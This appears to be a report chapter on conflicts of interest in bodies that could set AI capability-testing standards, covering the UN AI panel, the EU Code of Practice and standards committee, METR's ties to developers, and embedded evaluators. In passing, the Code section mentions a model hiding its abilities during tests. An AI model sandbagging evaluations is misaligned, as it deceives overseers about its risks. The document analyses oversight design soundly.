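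A draft resolution that the UN (2025) circulated in June told the Secretary-General to consider governments' nominations and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality. By 17 July, the UN (2025) draft had dropped both provisions and instead limited members from the same affiliation. The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), restored "due consideration" for governments' nominees and allows at most two members of any nationality or affiliation. An early draft from the UN (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution requires disclosure at nomination and throughout the term. It doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures.

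An open call for the UN panel in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Staff from the UN's digital office, its telecommunications agency (ITU) and UNESCO reviewed the applications, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a list of 40 people. About one applicant in 65 got a seat. The published list of members doesn't show which of them a government had nominated.

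The General Assembly voted on that list as a whole on 12 February 2026. UNRIC, the UN's information centre in Brussels, reports the result as 117 to 2 in *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Britain voted for it but urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. The resolution contains almost nothing on these procedures. Oweke attributes this to governments failing to agree on detailed rules and settling for a vague text.

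Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, whom Ukraine's representative described as managing a leading state-owned bank. The panel's only Russian member is Andrei Neznamov. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists him as a managing director at Sberbank, responsible for human-centric AI, and as chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. Ukraine overstated his role, since he runs one programme at the bank and not the bank itself. Still, Sberbank is majority state-owned and builds its own language models, so he was nominated by his government and is employed by an AI developer that it controls. The vote was on the whole list, so Ukraine could not vote against him alone.

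### Passports and payrolls

Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, presumably Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft lab in Kenya; Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce. Román Orús is co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that works on AI and quantum computing. The EU's independence rule would very probably exclude these five and Neznamov, who together make up 15% of the panel. Several other members have founded AI companies, and Jian Wang, one of the two Chinese members, founded Alibaba's cloud business before moving to a research laboratory.

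| | EU panel | UN panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size and term | 60 members, two years, renewable | 40 members, three years |
| Who appoints | the Commission | the General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Nationality | one to three per EU or EEA country, at most 12 others | at most two per country |
| Members with the same employer | no limit | at most two |
| Developer employees | barred during the term | allowed |
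| Declarations of interest | public | compulsory, with no duty to publish |

The UN's affiliation limit is a weak protection against industry influence. It prevents Google from holding three seats, but it would allow a panel of 40 company employees from 20 companies. In practice, the Secretary-General and the agencies that reviewed the candidates used their judgement to keep the number of company employees down.

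The nationality limit restricts national influence even less than it appears to. Only two members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, count as American, but eight hold posts at American universities, including an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon and a Latvian and a Senegalese at Princeton. Those universities depend partly on US government grants, and foreign staff need US visas. None of this suggests that any of the eight favours American interests, but someone worried about national capture should ask where members work and who funds them, as well as their nationality.

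Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger* warned that the limit could also exclude world-class talent. Being representative is worth that modest loss for a panel that reviews literature on health, labour and children's rights alongside AI capabilities. The loss would be greater for an elicitation body, because companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the panel's own report, and those two countries have four of its 40 members.

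### The criticism of July 2026

The panel published its preliminary report in July, about four months after its first meeting. Within days Tucker and colleagues, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, objected that the panel had not shown how it secured its independence. They stressed that they had no evidence of capture and didn't doubt the members' integrity.

Their most concrete complaint is that the report discloses too little. It contains no declarations of members' interests, and it names the donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth) without saying how much each gave, in what form or on what conditions. Spain has been especially involved. Besides donating, it helped steer the resolution through the General Assembly and hosted the panel's first working retreat in Madrid. There is no sign that Spain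 got anything in return, and it has little obvious reason to seek favours from an AI panel. The same arrangement with the United States or China would raise much stronger doubts about the panel's independence.

A second complaint, from Tucker and colleagues, is that the panel relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, although the panel itself warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems. flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a hostile blog post, gives an example. The report's account of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model cites two Anthropic pages and a post by a company in Anthropic's programme for early users.

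The panel has a partial defence, since its mandate is to summarise existing research and developers produce much of the research on frontier models. But AISI had published its own findings on Mythos within a week of the announcement, so the panel could have cited a government's test beside the company's. The same risk applies to elicitation, where members with no ties to a developer can still end up with its view of a model if they read only its results.

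The critics were too pessimistic about government influence. They found it unclear whether states could filter the panel's conclusions, as governments do when they approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says in that same report that it had full discretion over the content. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a September announcement of its first short brief, adds that the UN neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings. The critics also wanted a firewall between the panel and its secretariat. The UN's digital office coordinates the secretariat, although according to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give it that job. A partial firewall exists, since the panel has three people who help with drafting, and they report to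 the panel on substance and to the United Nations University on administration.

Tucker and colleagues proposed publishing every member's interests and the terms of every donation, and setting up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal. They also asked for pooled funding, published records of deliberations, and a clear account of where members disagree. Their article follows some of this advice. A note discloses that one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the editor adds that the publication has also taken money from the Omidyar Network. Neither fact weakens the argument, and disclosing them lets readers take both into account.

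The UN's response to concerns about members' interests has been limited. In September Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". The UN says publicly that members must disclose their interests, and that this duty and their service in a personal capacity help keep the panel impartial. In October Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) still listed the panel's "structural opacity" among their main objections in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*.

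### What the promise covers

Members of the UN panel have the legal status of UN experts on mission, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions about their work from any government or other source. EU members have a similar duty and may not delegate their responsibilities, so they can't send a colleague in their place. The promise gives a member good grounds for refusing an employer's order, but it doesn't stop a member from following the employer's wishes without being told. Neznamov would break his promise if he wrote what Sberbank told him to, but not if he simply shared the bank's views after years of working there.

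The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy (IPCC, 2024) distinguishes bias from conflict of interest. A strong opinion is a bias, which the IPCC handles by appointing people with other opinions. A conflict of interest exists only when someone could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions. By that test, Bengio's view that AI agents may escape human control is a bias, and a member's shares in a developer would be a conflict if the report could affect their price. But the policy covers only current interests. In AI the most valuable interest may be a job that a member has not yet been offered, and neither panel has a rule about that.

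The UN resolution also makes no provision for salaries. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that most members had two or three panel meetings a week while they were writing the report, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). People with full-time jobs can do that only if their employers let them. A company that gives its chief scientist the time is in effect making a donation to the panel, though the donation won't appear on the list of donors. The company can also withdraw that time at any moment, and the employee may not feel free to contradict it in the meantime.

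Bengio said that members also chose their own working groups. He described no check on whether a member's employer had a stake in the group's subject, so a developer's employee could apparently volunteer for the chapter on AI capabilities. That is a small risk in a broad literature review with 40 authors, but one such volunteer might be enough to decide the outcome in a committee choosing whether to set a token budget at four or five times the default.

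One large advantage of appointing experts in a personal capacity is that they can serve even when their governments object. The United States voted against appointing the UN panel's 40 members, but two of them are Americans. They work alongside members from China, Russia and Iran, a combination that no network of government institutes has achieved. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel, told the General Assembly that differences between nations had not been the hard part, and that scientists from every region had looked at the evidence and reached the same conclusions. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but the 40 members did sign a report.

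Ressa also acknowledged that when so many people must agree, "you build toward the center", and she told governments to read the report as the minimum of the panel's concern. Readers of a report can be told that the truth may be worse, but a test standard can't carry that caveat. If some members of a technical body want ten times the default budget and others will accept only four times, the body can agree only on four, and in the invented treaty the model passes at that budget.

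A member's signature also does not commit anyone else. The panel's report carries a disclaimer that nothing in it represents the position of any government, and the involvement of two Americans did not give the US government a reason to accept it. A treaty would have to secure governments' commitment by having them agree in advance to apply a standard written by people they cannot instruct.

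## Industry at the drafting table: Europe's AI code of practice and technical standards

The EU bars developers' employees from its scientific panel on AI, but it let AI companies help write the detailed rules under its AI Act. Outside experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, and the companies advised them. The Act's technical standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in workplaces and courts, come from a committee that includes company employees as ordinary members. Only the Code deals with elicitation, and it is probably the closest thing to an elicitation standard backed by a regulator.

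### What the Code asks of a tester

The Code is voluntary, but signing and following it gives a company a straightforward way to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are as good. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Testers have to minimise the risk that they bring out less than the model can do and the risk that the model hides its abilities during the test. The chapter's examples of suitable methods are familiar, from better prompts to fine-tuning.

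As a minimum, the clause also requires signatories to match both the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant risk scenario and the way customers will use it, for instance by giving it equivalent tools. The Code still doesn't quantify the misusers' abilities, and each company writes its own risk scenarios. If the developer in the invented treaty had to follow this clause, four times the default token budget might well be enough to match a lone criminal with a few hundred dollars, but ten times might be too little for a well-funded gang. The company chooses the scenario first, and the AI Office can question that choice when it reads the company's report.

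The chapter is more specific about what testers need. They should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough time, which for most methods means at least 20 business days. These rules apply to the full assessment a company carries out before release, but not to lighter tests during development.

"State of the art" is hard for an outsider to check. A regulator can compare a company's effort with published methods, but not with better ones the company may keep to itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the testing practices reported by eight developers with the clause. It records flexible token limits in some hacking tests, and some weapons-related tests that report whether any of five attempts succeeded. Such details show that a tester made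 an effort, but not whether a serious attacker would have made a bigger one.

### Nine authors and a thousand commenters

In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, to draft the Code. About 1,000 participants could comment through plenary sessions and workshops, according to Euronews (2025). Nine of the 13 signed the Safety and Security chapter, including the chairs Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The European Commission calls the authors independent experts. The chapter's cover gives their names and roles but no employers or declarations of interest, so readers have to look elsewhere to check their independence.

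Companies that develop general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. The fullest account is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation with LobbyControl. Both organisations campaign against corporate lobbying, and they relied on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the invited developers. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and insiders said they never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them.

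In the general meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones the AI Office should answer. They couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat. Civil-society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and one of them recalls officials saying that only minor changes were still possible. Google nevertheless complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers, which was true by headcount.

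Separate workshops can be defended because someone who drafts a rule on elicitation needs to hear from engineers what a long test run costs, which settings break and what a fine-tuned model does differently. Companies are unlikely to explain that on a call with hundreds of strangers. They may also hesitate to reveal unpublished methods in a workshop full of competitors. One-to-one meetings suit that purpose better, but they are the hardest for anyone else to check. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that, near the end of the process, the Commission held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and gave them exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz is a retired Commission director, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, the nonprofit behind the Athens Roundtable. Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't document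 the meetings.

The companies' need for privacy doesn't justify the harm done by withholding the minutes. With the minutes, an academic could have seen that a company considered a test too expensive and checked the price. Without them, the chairs had to judge such claims mostly by themselves.

The Commission also hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to help run the process. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft had chosen Wavestone to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, that Intellera's new owner called itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that several of the developers were paying members of CEPS. Euronews (2025) reported in June that the campaigners were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

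Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. Whether they do depends on what the contractors did. Booking meeting rooms gives little influence over a text, but insiders said the contractors also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. With a thousand participants, whoever writes the summary can decide which objections the drafters notice. A technical body could have strict rules for its members and still leave this job to a firm that works for the developers.

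### Which words changed

None of this shows that companies changed the Code. Showing that would require a company's request, a matching change in a later draft, and some reason to think the request caused the change.

The best example is large-scale illegal discrimination. The second draft put it among the systemic risks, which companies must always assess. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical words, for it to move to a list of optional risks, and the third draft moved it. The final text has four compulsory risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. Discrimination appears only as an example of what companies should consider when they look for further risks.

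The companies got the change they asked for, but their request may not have been the cause. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker software can discriminate too, so the chairs could have reached the same view on their own. The US government was also pressing the Commission to soften the Code. Still, the two competitors used the same wording, so they had plainly coordinated, and the timing is consistent with their having influenced the change. The copyright rules changed in a similar way. After companies objected to a duty to carry out "due diligence" on data from third parties, the third draft reduced this to reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information.

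There is no such evidence for the elicitation clause, which Corporate Europe Observatory doesn't mention. It quotes an unnamed person at a nonprofit who had seen "pushback" from industry on external evaluation, but who called it nothing compared with the fight over copyright. Neither Corporate Europe Observatory nor Nemitz and Oueslati link a change in either provision between drafts to a company's submission.

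The final rule on external evaluation contains two exceptions that a developer would welcome. A company can do without independent evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Industry may have asked for these exceptions, but the drafters may equally have added them because so few qualified evaluators exist.

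In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs left out key performance indicators, which are measurable targets, and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. They told participants not to expect indicators in the final version either. This decision probably mattered more for elicitation than any lobbying over the clause itself, because an indicator would have been the natural place to set a minimum token budget or number of attempts. Again, neither critical account connects the decision with a company's request.

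There is the least evidence about the period when companies had the most access. The campaigners published their investigation in April 2025, before the chairs wrote the final version. If companies really were the only ones with access to the latest text in June, they could have secured changes that would not appear in any published comparison.

Companies could also influence the text without asking for changes. The Commission wanted signatures, and Meta said in February, months before the final text, that it wouldn't sign. A civil-society participant told the campaigners that the Code would be "a joke" if the big developers stayed away. Drafters who know this may soften a clause in advance, and no archive of submissions will show it. Nemitz and Oueslati reply that the Commission could have adopted a stricter Code without the signatures and made it the official measure of compliance. That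 seems legally right, but the Commission would have had to be willing to quarrel with Washington. A red-lines treaty would be signed by governments rather than developers, and a developer's government could refuse to sign.

### The committee where companies have seats

The technical standards come from Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021. Its most important products are harmonised standards. Once the Commission approves one and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. For most companies, following these standards will be the easiest way to comply.

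Experts join through a European country's standards body, usually for a fee. A company with offices in several countries can therefore join several national bodies and send someone from each. In the working groups that write the drafts, experts speak for themselves and their employers. The national bodies vote on the finished drafts. The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but they cannot vote.

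CEN and CENELEC don't publish a membership list. Corporate Europe Observatory compiled one for *Bias baked in* (2025) by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and adding others described as members in colleagues' posts or conference profiles. It found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for corporations, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities or think tanks and 13 for civil-society groups, while 29 fell into other categories. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list. More than half of the corporate members came from European companies.

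The group's headline figure of 55% includes consultants as well as corporate employees, who alone make up 38%. Including consultants is reasonable in many cases, because they don't have to say who pays them, and insiders said that large companies hire some to represent them in countries where the companies have no office. Other consultants may work for hospitals or ministries.

The list is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says that more than 200 experts had registered. If there were exactly 200, the share of corporate and consultancy members could have been anywhere from 39%, if none of the missing 57 belonged to either group, to about 68%, if all of them did. Consultants have more reason than civil servants to report their membership online, because advertising a seat on the committee can win them clients, yet the campaigners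 see no reason to expect a bias in who reports it.

Responding to the count in January 2025, the European Commission acknowledged that industry was still in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, however, it told the Ombudsman that a questionnaire launched within JTC 21 in March 2025 had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

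The two surveys may be consistent. If the 24 consultants on the campaigners' list called themselves independents, everyone outside the corporations would make up 62% of the same 143 people. The questionnaire's results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't see how it treated consultants or how many members answered. In a reply attached to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC described their confidentiality rules and their efforts to inform the public but gave no membership figures.

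### Seats, pens and a rejected standard

Even a perfect count would reveal little about who shapes the text. An officer on one national AI committee told the campaigners that about twenty people follow the work there and at most five write the standards. An expert with long experience recalled a meeting where people from seven countries seemed to agree independently, but turned out to have the same line manager. Both spoke anonymously, and the second story may be an extreme case, but a headcount by country would not show that kind of connection.

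The clearest test of influence over the text was a dispute about quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its products up to standard. A global standard, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. A Microsoft employee had edited it and was also the European committee's editor for quality management. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it. The members instead agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The Commission also ruled it unsuitable, because it addresses risks to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights.

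That is good evidence that a company can hold the editor's post and still lose. But the companies had an earlier success in the global committee, where, the same expert said, nobody had challenged this notion of risk until Europeans tried to use it in law. By then a whole series of AI standards used it, and more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled global ones. Some of the resemblance is deliberate, since agreements with the global bodies give international standards priority. It also gives whoever writes the first version an advantage, even if the later committee is better balanced. An international technical body that took a developer's testing protocol as its first draft would probably have the same problem, because editing a protocol is easier than writing one.

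ISO/IEC 42001 was stopped because there were officials whose job was to compare it with a legal text. Seven Commission staff follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In February 2025 a dozen officials reviewed all its drafts against a checklist, whose requirements include reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. The Code's elicitation clause isn't subject to that checklist and would have trouble passing it. A reviewer who can't run the test will find it much harder to spot a token budget that is too low than a definition of risk that contradicts the law.

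### Exclusion and disclosure

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups to the standards committees. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that such a rule would shut out companies that provide AI systems and deprive the work of "much needed technical industry expertise". It added that private companies are the main users of the standards. The Commission accepts that loss of expertise on the scientific panel. The difference is defensible, since the panel may have to warn the AI Office about a particular company's model, while a committee on quality management mostly has to know how companies work. An elicitation body would need both kinds of knowledge, and its decisions would affect a handful of identifiable companies much more than a general standard does.

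Karen Yeung and a colleague, Shaw, would take politically contested standards away from such committees and have the Commission preside over "common specifications" instead, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Commission can issue these for high-risk systems but said in February 2026 that it wasn't planning to. Few public authorities have the staff to develop such specifications for elicitation.

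The Commission's argument for letting companies take part does not justify keeping their names secret. For the secrecy, it cites data protection, copyright and the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the standards they produce. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission properly reviews the substance of the standards. It also urged the Commission to push the standards bodies to be more open.

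The committee's internal platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. Until someone collected that information, a limit like the UN panel's, of two members per employer, would be unenforceable there.

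## Private evaluators that depend on the companies they test

A technical body could also recruit from small private evaluators such as METR, probably the best known. METR takes no fee from the companies whose models it tests, but it depends on them in other ways, and so would any committee member who came from METR.

### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR is funded mainly by donations. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, according to its *Updates*. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies.

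METR does accept free tokens, in amounts it calls significant, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For a released model this is a small favour, because METR could afford to buy the tokens. But nobody sells tokens for an unreleased model, so the developer decides how many the evaluator gets and how long it has access. In the invented treaty, a developer that supplied only four times the default budget would keep its model just under the limit without interfering in the analysis.

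The developer also decides whether an outside test happens. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate", and in most places the companies decide what is appropriate. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders usually get access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts. Outsiders rarely see the terms, and developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

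When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report. For an earlier report, on GPT-5, METR employee Lucas Sato listed the redactions: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public post that was not meant as robust formal oversight.

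That seems fair for a blog post. But by the same reasoning, company approval would be out of place in a test that enforces a red line, because such a test is clearly formal oversight.

Evaluators would also remain bound by confidentiality while serving on the body. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, from public to internally siloed, that cover its relationships with developers, its funding and its access to models. Suppose a METR employee on the technical body knows from a confidential test that one unpublished method doubles a model's score on hacking tasks. The employee could vote for a higher token budget but might not be allowed to tell the other members why.

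### A critical review, and what happened next

METR can still criticise a company in public. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR additional non-public material for a review, which also drew on confidential information from an earlier review. *Updates* dates the result to 8 May.

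METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests.

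METR also handled Anthropic's revisions well. Anthropic was planning changes to its report, so METR wrote a second review that anticipated them. It published both reviews, with an appendix on the process, and recommended that readers use the original. Without such a record, a company that corrects its report after seeing a critical draft can make the criticism look mistaken.

After criticising Anthropic, METR still tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. This is real evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer and keep its access. But METR had agreed with Anthropic on the question that mattered most commercially, and the criticism led only to some redrafting. A finding that kept a model off the market would strain the relationship far more.

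### Shares, and a standard written by evaluators

Evaluators have tried to agree on terms that would apply to every engagement. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1, to which METR contributed, according to METR's *Careers* page. The standard covers access to the model, the evaluator's freedom to do its own analysis, disclosure, and recusal for people who own shares in the company being tested. Evaluators also have their own rules, such as those in Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

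The recusal rule is the most relevant to a committee. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) endorses a version by Conrad Stosz and colleagues, which bars people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member directly hold equity in it.

Recusal works well for a test of one company's model but badly for a committee that sets the token budget for everyone. A member with Anthropic shares could gain from a standard that is lenient towards Anthropic or from one that is hard on OpenAI. Recusal would keep that member out of nearly every important vote, so it makes more sense for them to sell the shares or stay off the committee. But Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that people who leave AI companies often can't cash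 out their equity until some time has passed. Requiring members to sell would therefore exclude people who left recently, who have the most current knowledge of how developers elicit their own models' capabilities.

Brundage and colleagues would go further than a rule on shares, with standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. Making evaluators wait before they join a company addresses the risk that they will favour it in the hope of a job.

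They also grade audits by how much an outsider can conclude from them. At the lowest of four levels, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, even a fully independent evaluator may be unable to tell whether a developer has withheld a better elicitation method.

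Kalkar and colleagues report that American states have begun to legislate for independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI systems against set criteria. California offers them an official designation, Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five, and Virginia has commissioned a study. Illinois requires large frontier developers to be audited annually from 2028 by competent auditors who are financially independent of them.

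### One social world

Rules about financial ties are easier to write than rules about social ties. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 work by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who see "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and frontier companies' employees. The two groups often belong to the same professional and social networks and have similar ideas about what makes AI dangerous. The three writers fear a "monoculture" that would weaken scrutiny.

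METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies, presumably because it wants to hire the same people. The research on evaluators' independence also comes from a small group. Half of the eight people who wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on placing evaluators inside companies, had also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. The longer author list of *Frontier AI Auditing* includes staff of METR and Apollo Research, along with two members of the EU panel, Miles Brundage and Yoshua Bengio. Such overlap is unavoidable in a small field, and co-authorship is hardly a conflict of interest, but ten independent experts picked from those lists would already know each other's opinions.

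Evaluators with friends at the companies they test would not necessarily be lenient. They may want stricter tests than the public does if they share their friends' worries about catastrophes. Kalkar and colleagues are mostly concerned that evaluators will neglect everyday harms, such as those from software that screens job applicants. Some of these researchers work for evaluation organisations that could benefit from a broader market. Researchers have so far only described these ties among AI evaluators, and the measurements of how ties affect votes come from drug approval committees.

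For an elicitation standard, a shared blind spot seems a more likely problem than favouritism. Testers who trained on the same scaffolds may all miss a method that a criminal with different habits would try first. Disclosure forms won't reveal that gap, but appointing a few people from outside this field might, such as someone who breaks into corporate networks for a living and has never worked on language models.

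### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much deeper access. Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators, who have much the same access to a company's systems, staff and documents as an employee. Sam Altman made a similar commitment for OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier trials. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks working on Anthropic's systems. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident, but they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

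Unlike an outside tester, an evaluator embedded in a company could learn its private elicitation methods, read the log of every setting its engineers tried and ask them why they stopped.

Charnock and colleagues want the terms settled beforehand. Evaluators should get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and the company should have to give a reason for each refusal. The evaluators should publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can already order an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report when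 the blogger thezvi wrote about it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

One proposal for protecting trade secrets is to include cooling-off periods in evaluators' contracts. If a company drafted such a clause broadly, the clause could also keep the people who know most about the company's elicitation methods off an international committee for years.

Kalkar and colleagues report that, only weeks after the promises, tensions over releasing findings already threaten the independence of these arrangements. They propose giving the full report to the company and a separate oversight body, and publishing a structured statement of each evaluation's scope, result and limits. A company could dispute a finding but not suppress it, and an arbitrator would make the final decision on access. If the evaluator still lacked the evidence it needed, it could report that as its result, so a company would gain nothing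 by withholding logs.

The two groups disagree about whether companies should start hosting evaluators before such rules exist. Charnock and colleagues want companies to start now and expect stronger accountability to follow. Kalkar and colleagues think embedding evaluators on the companies' terms will make a developer's view of the subject look normal. They would also forbid evaluators from selling advice to the companies they test. That rule might affect Accenture, a consultancy that has partnered with Anthropic to set up an evaluation practice.

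Charnock and colleagues have the better case on knowledge, since nobody can write a good rule about logs they have never seen. But a developer that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it. The Future of Life Institute (2026) describes draft EU rules, as they stood in April, that would give the European Commission access to model weights and hosting infrastructure, at every level available to a developer's own employees. A developer could contest this right in court but could not simply withdraw it after a bad result.

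### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators learn a great deal from the employees they talk to. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. According to OpenAI, an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI did not say what they had shared.

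Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring. The researchers' letter says he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also fear that the dismissals have made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

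Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but neither is encouraging for a committee that wants company employees as independent experts. If OpenAI is right, an employee can lose their job over information policies that would also apply to someone advising a committee. If the researchers are right, the company punished candour. Either way, the employer decided afterwards which conversations had gone too far, and employees who saw this have good reason to say less.

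The UN panel's promise to take no instructions would not protect such an employee. Before seating employees, a body would at least need their employers to agree in writing on what those members could tell it.

### Auditors the factory could not choose

In all these arrangements, the developer still has a large say in who tests its models. The strongest evidence on what happens when a company loses that choice comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat.

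Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private firm to audit it. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

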